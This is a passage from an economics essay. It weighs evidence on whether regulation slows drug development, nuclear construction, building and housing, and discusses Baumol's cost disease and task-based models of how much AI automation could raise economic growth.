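Governments have started to change some of the rules. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to replace some animal tests with computer models and human tissue grown in the laboratory. Whether this helps will depend on how well the new tests predict results in patients. In June 2025 the FDA introduced vouchers that promise selected companies a decision within one or two months of applying for approval, instead of the usual ten to twelve. That would shorten a ten-year programme by about 8%. British regulations that took effect in April 2026 wrote into law a single combined review of each trial by the regulator and an ethics committee.

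None of these reforms shortens the time that patients spend in a trial, and drug development was not getting faster when the reforms began. Roland reports that development times grew in 2025, matching the longest of the past decade. Trials took longer, partly because companies struggled to enrol patients, and the gaps between successive trials also widened. It is too early to judge the reforms by these figures, because most of the drugs that companies finished developing in 2025 had entered trials many years earlier.

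## How much of the slowness of housing, energy and construction is due to regulation?

American nuclear plants whose construction began in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars. Plants begun ten years later cost nine times as much, according to the Institute for Progress. Safety rules multiplied over the same period, and reactor designs, wages and the performance of construction crews also changed. Many people blame the rules for the higher cost, but measuring their effect requires separating it from the effects of the other changes.

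### Nuclear power

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, tried to trace cost overruns to their sources component by component. Across 107 American plants, the cost of a plant more than doubled with each doubling of the country's cumulative nuclear capacity. Repeating a design didn't lower costs, which rose within all four of the standard designs they examined. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest.

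Detailed accounts for one common Westinghouse reactor design, divided into 61 items, cover 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary site buildings made up 72% of the increase in cost over that period. The engineers who last updated the government's cost database, in 1988, blamed many causes, including new safety rules, constant redesign, work that crews had to redo, and low morale. They didn't estimate how much each contributed.

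To get closer to an estimate, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. The cost of each material in the building is roughly

volume × (price per unit of volume + hourly wage / volume installed per hour).

Costs can therefore rise because of thicker walls, more expensive materials, higher wages or slower work. Between 1976 and 1987 the design stayed the same, but workers installed about 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour. Between 1987 and 2017 Westinghouse switched to a design that relies less on operators to cool the reactor in an emergency, which required a steel shell five times as thick.

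The researchers then judged the cause of each change, using patents, journal papers and surveys of workers. They attribute roughly 30% of the building's cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety inspections and supervision that interfered with work on site. They attribute another 30% or so to research and development, including the new design, and the remaining 40% or so to declining performance that no rule directly required. In one survey, for example, workers blamed missing materials and tools for 27% of their unproductive time.

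The 30% figure applies only to the containment building, whose direct costs were just 3–4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987. It probably understates the full effect of safety rules on that building, because safety was one of the aims of the new design and constant inspection may have contributed to the low morale. The study is evidence that regulation was a substantial cause of the increase, but not the only one.

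Another approach is to compare countries. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) gives costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all the reactors ever built, whereas earlier studies covered only the United States and France. Costs rose much more slowly in many of the other countries, and in South Korea they fell. Pielke adds in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that Japan built its reactors in about 48 months on average, and that French costs rose only modestly within a series of identical plants. The larger French increases came when the country moved to more complex designs.

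Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, accuse Lovering and her colleagues of cherry-picking data. They also object to the use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if the plant were built in one night. At Vogtle in Georgia, which has the newest American reactors, financing nearly doubled the total. This objection matters for regulation because much of the cost of a rule that mainly causes delay is extra interest. There is also very little independently verified cost data from South Korea or Japan.

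Even so, the comparison makes it hard to argue that reactors must become more expensive as a country builds more of them. It is weaker evidence about whether American rules were to blame. South Korea also has a nuclear safety regulator, and a small group of companies there built similar reactors one after another, while American utilities ordered different plants from different builders.

### Is the fall in construction productivity real?

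Nuclear plants are an extreme case of a wider problem. Productivity in American construction kept up with the rest of the economy until the late 1960s. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) reports that output per construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Manufacturing output per worker rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020.

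The measured fall in construction productivity may be a statistical error. To measure real output, statisticians take the industry's revenue, subtract purchased materials and services, and divide the result by a price index. Since 1970 the construction index has risen by 2.1 percentage points a year more than prices in general. When Goolsbee and Syverson use the general price index instead, the fall disappears and construction nearly keeps pace with the economy. So if the construction index misses improvements in quality, it could make productivity appear to fall when it hasn't.

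They therefore counted houses, which doesn't require a price index. D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues did the same over a longer period in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (2023).

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Single-family homes per worker in that industry | 2.63 a year (early 1990s) | 2.35 a year (late 2010s) |
| Apartments per worker in that industry | 10.6 a year (early 1990s) | 10.0 a year (late 2010s) |
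| Homes per employee of general building contractors | 0.96 (1939) | 0.98 (2022) |
| Cars per worker in car manufacturing | 4.8 (1939) | about 25 (2020) |

Houses have become larger, so the number of homes understates what builders produce. But the floor area of single-family homes built per worker grew by only 0.5% a year from 1990 to 2020, a quarter of the rate of productivity growth in the whole economy. Goolsbee and Syverson also found no shortage of investment, as capital per worker rose slightly faster in construction than elsewhere.

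Better insulation, wiring and materials are harder to measure than floor area. *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction* (Garcia and Molloy, 2023) estimates how much of this improvement the price index misses. Its highest estimate is 0.5 percentage points a year, according to *Five Decades of Decline* (Yeh, 2025). Over 50 years, that would raise the final level of productivity by 28%, turning a 40% fall into a 23% one. Measurement error therefore explains part of the decline, but correcting it would not bring construction's growth up to normal.

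Other countries have a milder version of the same problem. Goolsbee and Syverson found that in 29 countries from 1996 to 2019, construction productivity grew by an average of 0.4% a year, compared with 1.6% for their whole economies. It fell in 16 of the countries. American zoning alone can't explain this pattern.

### Land-use rules and small builders

D'Amico and colleagues argue that land-use rules made builders less productive by keeping them small. In their model, larger projects are less likely to be approved. Above a small threshold, the probability that a project with *b* homes wins approval is proportional to *b*^(−*ρ*), where *ρ* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher where rules are stricter. Multiplying this probability by the project's size gives the expected number of homes, which is proportional to *b*^(1−*ρ*). If *ρ* is 0.5, a builder who proposes 100 homes instead of 25 is half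 as likely to win approval and can expect to build only twice as many homes.

Builders respond to rules on projects by proposing smaller projects. A hundred sites with two houses each are harder for a manager to supervise than two sites with a hundred houses each, so companies stay small too, and a small company has less reason to invest in better methods. The model also predicts that rules that make it expensive to start a company would leave fewer and larger companies, so the small size of firms suggests that rules on projects are the cause.

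American builders were once much larger. From 1947, Levitt & Sons built about 17,000 nearly identical houses on Long Island. It divided the work into 26 steps, each done by a specialised crew that moved from house to house, and was soon finishing more than 35 houses a day. D'Amico and colleagues estimate that the largest 1% of projects supplied 37% of new single-family homes in 1950–51 and 24% in 2018–19. Today about 40% of the people who build new single-family homes work for firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2% in manufacturing.

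Home-building firms with at least 500 employees build about four times as many homes per worker as the smallest firms. If half of that relationship is causal, making American home-building firms as large as manufacturers would raise their output per worker by about 60%. But one half is a guess, and the true share could be low because being more productive also helps builders grow. If only a tenth of the relationship is causal, the gain would be 12%.

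The direct evidence on regulation is weaker. D'Amico and colleagues compared metropolitan areas using a survey of local land-use rules. Areas with rules one standard deviation stricter, roughly the difference between Atlanta and San Francisco, had about 5% less revenue per construction worker and 20% fewer homes built per resident. If each such increase in strictness cut productivity by 5%, a 40% fall would require more than nine of them.

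But comparing cities may miss part of the effect. If strict rules across much of the country discourage companies from developing better building methods, builders in Atlanta go without those methods too. Projects in Atlanta are about as small as those elsewhere, which is consistent with a nationwide effect, but also with local rules having little influence on project size.

Lesprom's *US construction labor productivity falls 30% from 1970 to 2024* reports an estimate that tighter regulation since the 1960s has reduced American construction productivity growth by 0.7 percentage points a year, with approval delays having the largest effect. Between 1970 and 2020, construction productivity fell by about 1% a year while productivity in the whole economy doubled, growing 1.4% a year, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. On these figures, regulation accounts for a little under a third of the gap and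 unmeasured quality for up to a fifth, which leaves about half for everything else. This arithmetic is rough and combines estimates from separate studies, but it is a reasonable starting point.

### House prices

Rules can also make homes expensive without making builders less productive. If a city allows few new homes, buyers bid up the price of existing homes and of land with permission to build. D'Amico and colleagues note that new American homes are about twice as expensive in real terms as in 1960, but the cost of building a standard house rose by only 18% between 1985 and 2021. Differences in building costs explain little of the variation in home prices between cities.

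Most housing economists have blamed land-use rules for these differences. If they are right, rising incomes should add more homes and raise prices less in cities that permit building than in cities that restrict it. Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025), in *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth*, found instead that income growth had nearly the same effect on prices and on the number of homes in cities with tight constraints as in cities with loose ones. They conclude that relaxing the rules may not make housing more affordable.

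The economist Salim Furth objected that Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025) had used growth in a city's total income, which itself depends on housing. A city that blocks new homes also keeps out new workers, so its total income grows less. They reject this criticism in *Response to Furth (2025)*, and the dispute continues. In *Frequently Asked Questions*, they say they do think housing supply matters, and that their result concerns only the measured differences in supply between cities.

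Building may have become difficult nearly everywhere. Glaeser and Gyourko (2025) report that Miami, Tampa and Phoenix ranked first, fifth and ninth in price growth among 20 large metropolitan areas from 2000 to 2024. All three had a reputation as easy places to build. If they have since become more like the coastal cities, a comparison between cities would show little difference even if land-use rules were raising prices in all of them.

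### Baumol's cost disease

The main rival explanation for rising prices is Baumol's cost disease, which doesn't depend on regulation. Wages throughout the economy rise with productivity in fast-improving sectors, so slow-improving services become relatively more expensive.

Suppose that car workers and music teachers both earn $20 an hour. A car takes 1,000 hours of work and costs $20,000, and an hour's lesson costs $20. Car makers then learn to build a car in 500 hours, and competition for workers doubles their wage to $40. The car still costs $20,000. But music teachers will leave for the car factory unless they earn $40 too, so the lesson now costs $40, even though nothing about music teaching has changed. In general,

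growth in the relative price of the slow sector ≈ productivity growth in the fast sector − productivity growth in the slow sector.

If productivity grows by 2% a year in one sector and not at all in another, the price of the second sector's output doubles relative to the first's in 35 years. People can still afford the second sector's output because their wages have also doubled.

Helland and Tabarrok (2019), in *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?*, argue that the Baumol effect explains rising prices in education and health care better than regulation or waste does. American spending per school pupil rose more than fivefold between 1950 and 2013 after inflation. Administration's share of spending at public universities stayed close to 16% from 1980 to 2014, although many people blame administrators for rising costs. The cost of skilled labour did rise. Americans also employ more teachers per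 pupil and more doctors per person than they used to. Helland and Tabarrok take this as evidence for the Baumol effect, since people would normally buy less of something that had merely become more wasteful to produce.

They then compared 139 industries from 1987 to 2016. Prices rose most where total factor productivity grew least, especially in industries that employ many graduates. The amount of regulation had little relationship with price increases. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that usually favours lighter regulation, published these results, so they are unlikely to reflect a bias in favour of regulation.

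The test has two weaknesses. Helland and Tabarrok measured regulation from the text of federal rules, so they missed zoning, building codes and most occupational licensing, which states and cities control. Statisticians also use the same price indexes to calculate productivity, so an index that exaggerates price increases makes productivity look worse, and this may explain some of the relationship between prices and productivity.

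In Econlib's *Why the Prices Are So Damn High*, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that a rule can raise prices without changing. A rent ceiling of $500 does nothing when rents are $200, but causes a shortage once market rents pass $500. Likewise, a law that reserves a task for doctors becomes more expensive as doctors' wages rise, because patients can't switch to nurses. Caplan also argues that government spending on schools and health care increases demand, and doubts that Baumol's effect explains even half of the price increases.

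Tabarrok replied, in a passage that Econlib quotes, that the industries with the biggest increases in regulation should then have had the biggest increases in prices, and that they apparently did not. That doesn't answer Caplan's point about constant rules. Kling raises a better objection in *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered*. He shares much of Caplan's view but concedes that health spending has risen at about the same rate in most rich countries. Policies specific to the United States can't easily explain that, although Kling adds that patients in most of these countries pay little out of pocket.

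The price of plastic surgery is hard for both sides to explain. Econlib reports that it rose by 32% while consumer prices rose by 47%. Baumol's effect should have made plastic surgery relatively more expensive, since it needs highly paid surgeons. But those surgeons need licences like any others, so the slower price rise points more to who pays, which is usually the patient, than to licensing.

Baumol's effect and regulation are compatible explanations for rising construction costs. Goolsbee and Syverson found that pay in construction grew about as fast as in the rest of the economy even as construction productivity fell, as Baumol would predict. But his theory takes slow productivity growth as given, and regulation may be one reason for it. Helland and Tabarrok themselves say the theory doesn't explain why subway lines in New York and Los Angeles cost 2 to 10 times as much as in other rich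 countries. They blame union contracts that require inefficient methods and a legal system that gives many people a chance to block a project.

### Solar panels and batteries

Solar power and batteries allow a comparison between factory production and on-site installation within one sector. Solar modules have become thousands of times cheaper since 1956, after inflation. Battery packs cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $115 in 2024, according to the research company BloombergNEF. But getting permission to use them on the American grid has become slower. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from applying for a grid connection to starting operation, compared with less than two years for one completed in 2008.

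This contrast doesn't by itself show that regulation is to blame, because site work is harder to standardise than factory work, and part of the wait for a grid connection is for new lines and transformers. Comparing places that use the same equipment under different rules is more informative. Texas lets new power plants connect without first paying for upgrades to distant parts of the grid, but the grid operator may cut their output when lines are full. Projects generally connect faster there than in the rest of the country.

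Australian households pay less than half as much per watt for rooftop solar as American households do, though the panels are much the same. Lower wages don't explain the difference. Australia's simpler permits and inspections probably explain some of it, but American installers also spend far more on finding customers.

Site work can become cheaper when the same job repeats often enough. The full cost of building a large American solar farm, including labour, fell by about three quarters between 2010 and 2023. Solar farms need local permission, as apartment blocks do, but once a developer has it, crews can install thousands of identical panels.

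### Regulated fields that improved

Cars are among the most heavily regulated consumer products, with rules on crash safety, emissions and fuel economy. Yet new vehicles cost half as much in real terms as they did in 1950, according to Helland and Tabarrok. Car repair faces far fewer rules, but its price has risen by 75%. Faults differ from car to car and each one takes a mechanic's time, so Baumol's explanation fits these price changes much better than regulation does.

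Farming offers an even simpler example of slowness that regulation did not cause. The average strawberry farm grew 3,123 pounds an acre in 1950, and the most advanced indoor farms now grow 125,000. Huckleberry yields have not improved at all, because nobody has managed to domesticate the plant and pickers still have to find the berries in the wild.

These cases suggest that the amount of regulation matters less than how it applies. A car maker has to satisfy the rules only once per model, which gives large companies an advantage. A home builder needs permission for each site, and large projects attract the most opposition. D'Amico and colleagues make the same distinction between manufacturing and construction. This distinction would also help explain why South Korea and France did better with nuclear power when they repeated a design.

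Some fields improved after governments removed rules. Air fares fell after the United States deregulated airlines in the late 1970s. But overall, fares have fallen only modestly since 1950, and planes have not become much faster since the first generation of jets.

### What the rules bought

A safer reactor produces the same electricity as a more dangerous one, so output statistics include the cost of safety but not the benefit, which can be large. When part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside. The reactor at Chernobyl had no such building. Expensive safety rules also do harm that the statistics leave out, because utilities that gave up on nuclear power often burned coal instead, and coal causes hundreds of times as many deaths per unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution.

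Building codes are easier to evaluate. After Hurricane Andrew destroyed tens of thousands of homes in 1992, Florida adopted a stricter statewide code. Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018) estimated that the new code reduced windstorm losses by up to 72%, and that each extra dollar spent on building prevented about six dollars of damage. If the price index adjusted properly for quality, a stronger roof would count as extra output. Garcia and Molloy's estimate of the quality improvements that the index misses should therefore include some of the value of these codes.

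Nobody has a comparable estimate for the benefits of land-use rules. Existing residents value quiet streets, views and short queues at traffic lights, but these benefits aren't included in homes per worker or industry revenue. Buyers don't seem to care much whether a developer built 20 homes or 1,000. D'Amico and colleagues found that houses in large developments sell at a discount of less than 2% to similar houses nearby. Keeping projects small benefits mainly the existing neighbours and harms others, including would-be residents who have no vote in the town.

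## How much can the economy grow if only some sectors speed up?

Dourado argued in 2023 that better software cannot remove the main obstacles in housing, energy, transport and health. If he is right, AI could transform daily life and still leave productivity flat. Most of the obstacles he describes are rules and political fights. Supersonic flight over the United States had been illegal for 50 years when he wrote, so better tools for designing aircraft could not bring it back. American estate agents still took nearly 6% of the price of most homes, although buyers had been able to search online for many years.

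Dourado expected AI to transform media, but he doubted that this would add much to growth. As a child in Portugal in the late 1980s he had two television channels, and he guesses that he now has a million times as much to read and watch. Another millionfold increase might not change his life at all, because he already spends his effort deciding what to ignore. The first online video he saw, a surfing clip, ran at about one frame per second, and he thought online video would never work. He was badly wrong about the technology, but says he would have been right to predict that it would never contribute meaningfully to economic growth.

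The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) makes a similar argument with numbers. Manufacturing, law and banking make up roughly 20% of the American and British economies, so doubling productivity in all three would raise total output by only 20%. This calculation assumes that extra output from a sector is worth the same however much of it people already have. Dourado's experience of television suggests that it is worth less as people get more, and economists have a standard formula that accounts for this.

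### A production function with weak links

A production function gives total output in terms of what goes into it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the economy as a long list of tasks and combine them as follows:

*Y* = *Z* × (Σ *α*ᵢ*Y*ᵢ^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1)).

Here *Y* is total output and *Y*ᵢ is the amount of task *i* that gets done, such as the amount of software written or wiring installed. The weight *α*ᵢ reflects the task's importance, and *Z* covers improvements that affect all tasks equally. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one task can replace another. If a task becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, buyers reduce their relative use of it by *σ*%. When *σ* is below one, every task is a weak link, meaning that no amount of the other tasks can make up for its absence.

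The formula is simplest when *σ* is one half. Both exponents then equal −1, and

*Y* = *Z* / (Σ *α*ᵢ/*Y*ᵢ).

Each task adds one term to the sum in the denominator, and in a competitive market that term's share of the sum equals the task's share of total spending, *s*. If AI makes the task infinitely productive, its term falls to zero and the sum shrinks to 1 − *s* of its old size, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. Making half of the economy infinitely productive would only double output. This is Amdahl's law applied to the whole economy. The same law limits how much time faster drug discovery can save.

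For any elasticity below one, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1−*σ*)).

The table shows this factor for several shares and elasticities. Jones and Tonetti use a share of one third for all work a remote employee could do at a computer.

| Share of spending on tasks that become infinitely productive | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
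| One third (all computer-based work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Once AI can do a large share of the work, the predicted growth depends heavily on the elasticity chosen. If AI did everything except the last 5%, output would rise less than fourfold at an elasticity of 0.3 and 8,000-fold at 0.75. At an elasticity of one, reducing the cost of software alone to zero would make output infinite, which is a good reason to think the true figure is lower.

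The table understates the gains because it holds the output of all other tasks at its old level, which assumes that a programmer whose job disappears does nothing afterwards. If the people and equipment that AI frees were equally useful elsewhere, the exponent would be 1/(1−*σ*). With *σ* at one half, free software would then add 4% instead of 2%, and making half the economy free would quadruple output instead of doubling it. Programmers can't immediately become electricians, so the gain would probably start near the lower figure and rise as people changed jobs. But even with this correction, the 20% gain in The Korea Times is too high for an elasticity of one half. Doubling productivity in a fifth of the economy would add 11% before anyone changed jobs and 13% afterwards.

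Failures reduce output far more than equally large improvements raise it. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports an example from a later version of Jones and Tonetti's work. A tenfold productivity gain in tasks worth 1% of GDP raises output by less than 1%, but a tenfold loss in the same tasks immediately cuts output by 68%. The formula gives a 68% loss if *σ* is 0.2 and about 8% if *σ* is 0.5, so the asymmetry matters more than the exact number. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that AI's harms could therefore arrive sooner than its benefits, for example if someone used it to hack the financial system.

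### How strong are the weak links?

Nobody has directly measured *σ*, the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3, mainly because studies of how easily companies replace workers with machines tend to find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that these figures are upper limits for *σ*, since companies in those studies could also change which tasks they gave to machines.

They also look at how much the economy spends on computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, companies should have spent a growing share of their income on it. The share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0%, as we would expect if the elasticity is below one.

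Jones adds that people with 100 million times as many transistors on their desks are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide which problems to give the computer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) asks whether anyone in 1970, knowing how cheap computing would become, would have predicted that American growth would stay at 2%. Most people would surely have predicted faster growth.

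This history is good evidence about computers that people use as tools, but weaker evidence about AI that decides which problems to work on, because a machine that takes over a new task removes a weak link rather than improving a task that machines already did. A forecast therefore needs both the elasticity and an estimate of how fast machines take over new tasks.

### Automation since 1950

In Jones and Tonetti's model, people or machines can do each task:

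*Y*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ*K*ᵢ + *h*ᵢ*L*ᵢ,

where *K*ᵢ is the capital that a company uses for the task, *L*ᵢ is the labour, and *m*ᵢ and *h*ᵢ are how productive each one is. (The letters *m* and *h*, for machine and human, replace the paper's Greek ones.) The company picks whichever is cheaper.

In this model, a gradual switch from people to machines does not itself raise productivity. A company switches when the two cost the same, so it saves nothing at first. It gains later, because the machine keeps improving much faster than a person would have.

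Jones and Tonetti use this idea to divide up the growth of total factor productivity:

productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement).

Baseline growth covers human improvement and everything else that raises productivity on all tasks. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, baseline growth is estimated at no more than −0.1% a year, and machines are estimated to have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying that gap by capital's average share of income, 0.35, and adding baseline growth gives the measured growth of about 1.2% a year (−0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6).

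They then imagine that companies had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never given them a new task. At least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. Total factor productivity would have risen by only about 12% over the next 73 years, instead of rising about 2.4-fold as it did. The tasks that machines already did in 1950 would have become so cheap that almost nothing was spent on them, so further improvement would hardly have mattered.

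The weakest part of this calculation is the data on automation, which Jones and Tonetti got from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. The tool listed at least 100 essential tasks for each sector and estimated how much of each task machines did in different years. By its estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

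These estimates are hard to judge, partly because each list includes only tasks that already existed at the start of the period. The researchers also made at least one mistake in their instructions. In the prompt for the car industry, they asked ChatGPT to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, wording that must be left over from the agriculture version. In the March 2026 draft, they planned to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers varied.

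The results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate being roughly right. If the true rate was half that estimate, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the minimum loss from freezing automation falls from 87% of productivity growth to less than 4%. Changing the elasticity affects the results less, since even at 0.1 the loss is at least 57%. The claim that automation drove most past growth is plausible, but the 87% figure relies on one AI model's account of the last 75 years.

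### From 2.5% growth to an explosion

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Higher output pays for more research, which produces ideas that improve machines, so machines take over more tasks and output rises again. New ideas arrive at the rate

d*Q*/d*t* = *q*ₜ*R*^*λ* × *Q*^*φ*, with *q*ₜ constant,

where *Q* is the stock of ideas, *R* is spending on research, and *λ* and *φ* describe how well spending and past ideas help researchers find new ones. Jones and Tonetti set *λ* to 1 and *φ* to −2. With these values, every doubling of the stock makes the next 1% of growth in ideas eight times as expensive.

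In one of two main scenarios, machines keep improving at their historical pace across private business. Growth in income per person then rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth.

The other scenario assumes that machines in every sector improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means that growth becomes too fast for the model to describe.

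These dates should not be taken literally, because the simulation begins in 2020. Growth in the fast scenario starts at 4.2% a year, a rate the American economy has not sustained since 2020. Under the same assumptions, an economy that switched to computer-like improvement in 2027 would reach the explosion in the late 2060s.

Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines can learn the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some jobs for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. If machines never learn such tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. This would be the most extreme form of Baumol's cost disease. At the historical pace of automation, however, the simulations with and without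 such permanent human tasks look the same for the next 75 years.

The results have changed between drafts. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft put income in 2060 at 19% above trend instead of 13%. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) reports that at a February seminar they attributed around half of past growth to automation, well below the 87% in the March draft, though the share depends partly on how one defines automation's contribution. The fast scenario has become faster since March, with growth reaching 13% in Jones's May slides, compared with just under 10% for 2040 in the March draft. Jones and Tonetti published a newer version of the paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research on 23 November 2026, so the March figures are not final. Still, growth accelerates slowly in all these versions if automation continues at its past pace.

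*AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of Jones's essay, says that growth could eventually exceed 5% a year if AI removes nearly all the weak links. It also discloses that Jones has been a paid employee of the AI company Anthropic, on leave from Stanford, since 30 June 2026. He completed the essay before Anthropic approached him.

### Would AI change the model itself?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as a way to measure past automation but doubts that it will persuade anyone who expects AI to be different. He points out that almost nothing in the model would have surprised a growth economist ten years ago. In particular, it doesn't separately account for AI speeding up AI research.

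One of Coey's objections is that new ideas in the model improve machines by the same percentage on all tasks, but companies have strong incentives to work on bottlenecks, because a bottleneck that makes a product expensive also makes a solution valuable. The criticism is fair, but those incentives existed in the past too, so their effects are already part of the historical rate of automation. Construction has been an expensive bottleneck for decades without attracting enough innovation to fix it. The objection is strongest if AI makes it much easier to solve whichever problem a company chooses.

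He also suggests that AI could change the parameters of research, by helping scientists combine earlier work or choose better experiments. The model can be used to check how much this matters. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback loop in a number, Φ, proportional to *λ*/(1−*φ*). Growth eventually settles at a constant rate if Φ is below one, and explodes if it is above one. Φ is 0.95 in the historical scenario and 2.06 in the fast one.

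If AI raised *φ* from −2 to −1 and nothing else changed, Φ in the historical scenario would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4. Growth would then explode, but not soon. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the number of years until the explosion,

1 / ((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate),

which comes to nearly 120 years for an economy that starts at 2% growth. Even this may be too short, since the same formula gives 23 years for the fast scenario, where the full simulation takes about 40. A moderate improvement in research productivity therefore changes the distant future much more than the next few decades.

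Coey's other main proposal is to add "digital workers", which companies could create by investing in AI. This would relieve the shortage of human labour. But Jones and Tonetti already allow a machine to replace a person completely on any task, so a digital worker is similar to a machine that can suddenly do many more tasks. How much digital workers would change their forecast depends on how quickly these workers learned the remaining tasks.

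### Robots and the end of human weak links

In the blog Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mainly about how fast automation will happen. He expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker around 2030, and the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. He thinks their model would produce similar growth with his assumptions about automation.

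McCluskey points out that their data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI had much effect on the economy. A steady trend in those figures is therefore weak evidence that automation will stay slow. He also cites METR's finding that AI models can complete longer and longer tasks. But METR mostly tests software work, and his claim that physical work will follow the same pattern is much less certain. He considers robot hardware an ordinary engineering problem. It may be, but such problems can take a long time. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, whose development has taken more than 20 years, counting from a driverless race in 2005.

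McCluskey also says that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. That is true in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, where all machines improve at the same rate. Real machines improve at very different rates, and the slow ones could become weak links too.

Suppose robots do all the work, and spending starts evenly divided between tasks that improve by 36% a year, like chips, and tasks that improve by 3%, like electric motors. If *σ* is one half and resources can move freely, productivity at first grows by nearly 20% a year. But as the fast tasks become cheap, a larger share of spending goes to the slow ones, and productivity growth falls to about 9% after ten years and just under 5% after 20. McCluskey partly allows for this, since he expects energy and other physical limits to replace human labour as the main constraint.

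Slow improvement in machines would not necessarily mean slow economic growth, though, because a fully automated economy could also build more of them. Today, extra machines eventually run short of people to operate them. If machines did all the work, total output would grow at roughly this rate even without better technology:

growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation.

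Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20% of its output, its capital is worth 2.5 years of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. These figures give growth of 20% × 0.4 − 5%, or 3% a year. If each unit of capital produced four times as much, growth would be 27% a year. But while robots can build more robots, they cannot make more land, and the supply of minerals or permission to build may not grow as fast either.

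*Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, examines whether AI could speed up growth roughly tenfold, comparable to the acceleration of the Industrial Revolution. The possibility that the workforce could multiply rapidly is central to the review. Human population no longer rises automatically with output, but an AI workforce could, because a richer economy would pay for more computers and robots. More workers would also produce more ideas, which everyone can use at once.

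Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judged most of them unlikely to prevent such growth by themselves. But they thought high confidence was unjustified, partly because they could not tell how strict regulation would be or how tightly physical inputs would limit production. Their argument is about AI that can replace people across most of the economy, so it does not contradict Jones and Tonetti's result that making only some tasks free adds little. The two sides disagree mainly about how soon AI will reach the remaining tasks and what would be scarce afterwards.

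*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes more recent theoretical work by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can become infinite in finite time despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) believe that AI capabilities have already begun to rise rapidly, but they consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and offer 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They recommend thinking about future income before choosing a growth rate. Over 15 years, annual growth of 4.7% would double income, while 16.6% would multiply it by ten. Moll and Imas have also bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

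| Source | Growth | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, historical scenario | 2.5% by 2075 | machines take over tasks at about the past rate |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% over the next 10–15 years | powerful AI spreads with long delays |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast scenario (March draft) | nearly 10% by 2040 | machines everywhere improve as in the computer industry |
| McCluskey | at least 30% by 2040 | robots match typical workers around 2030 |

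### What people would buy

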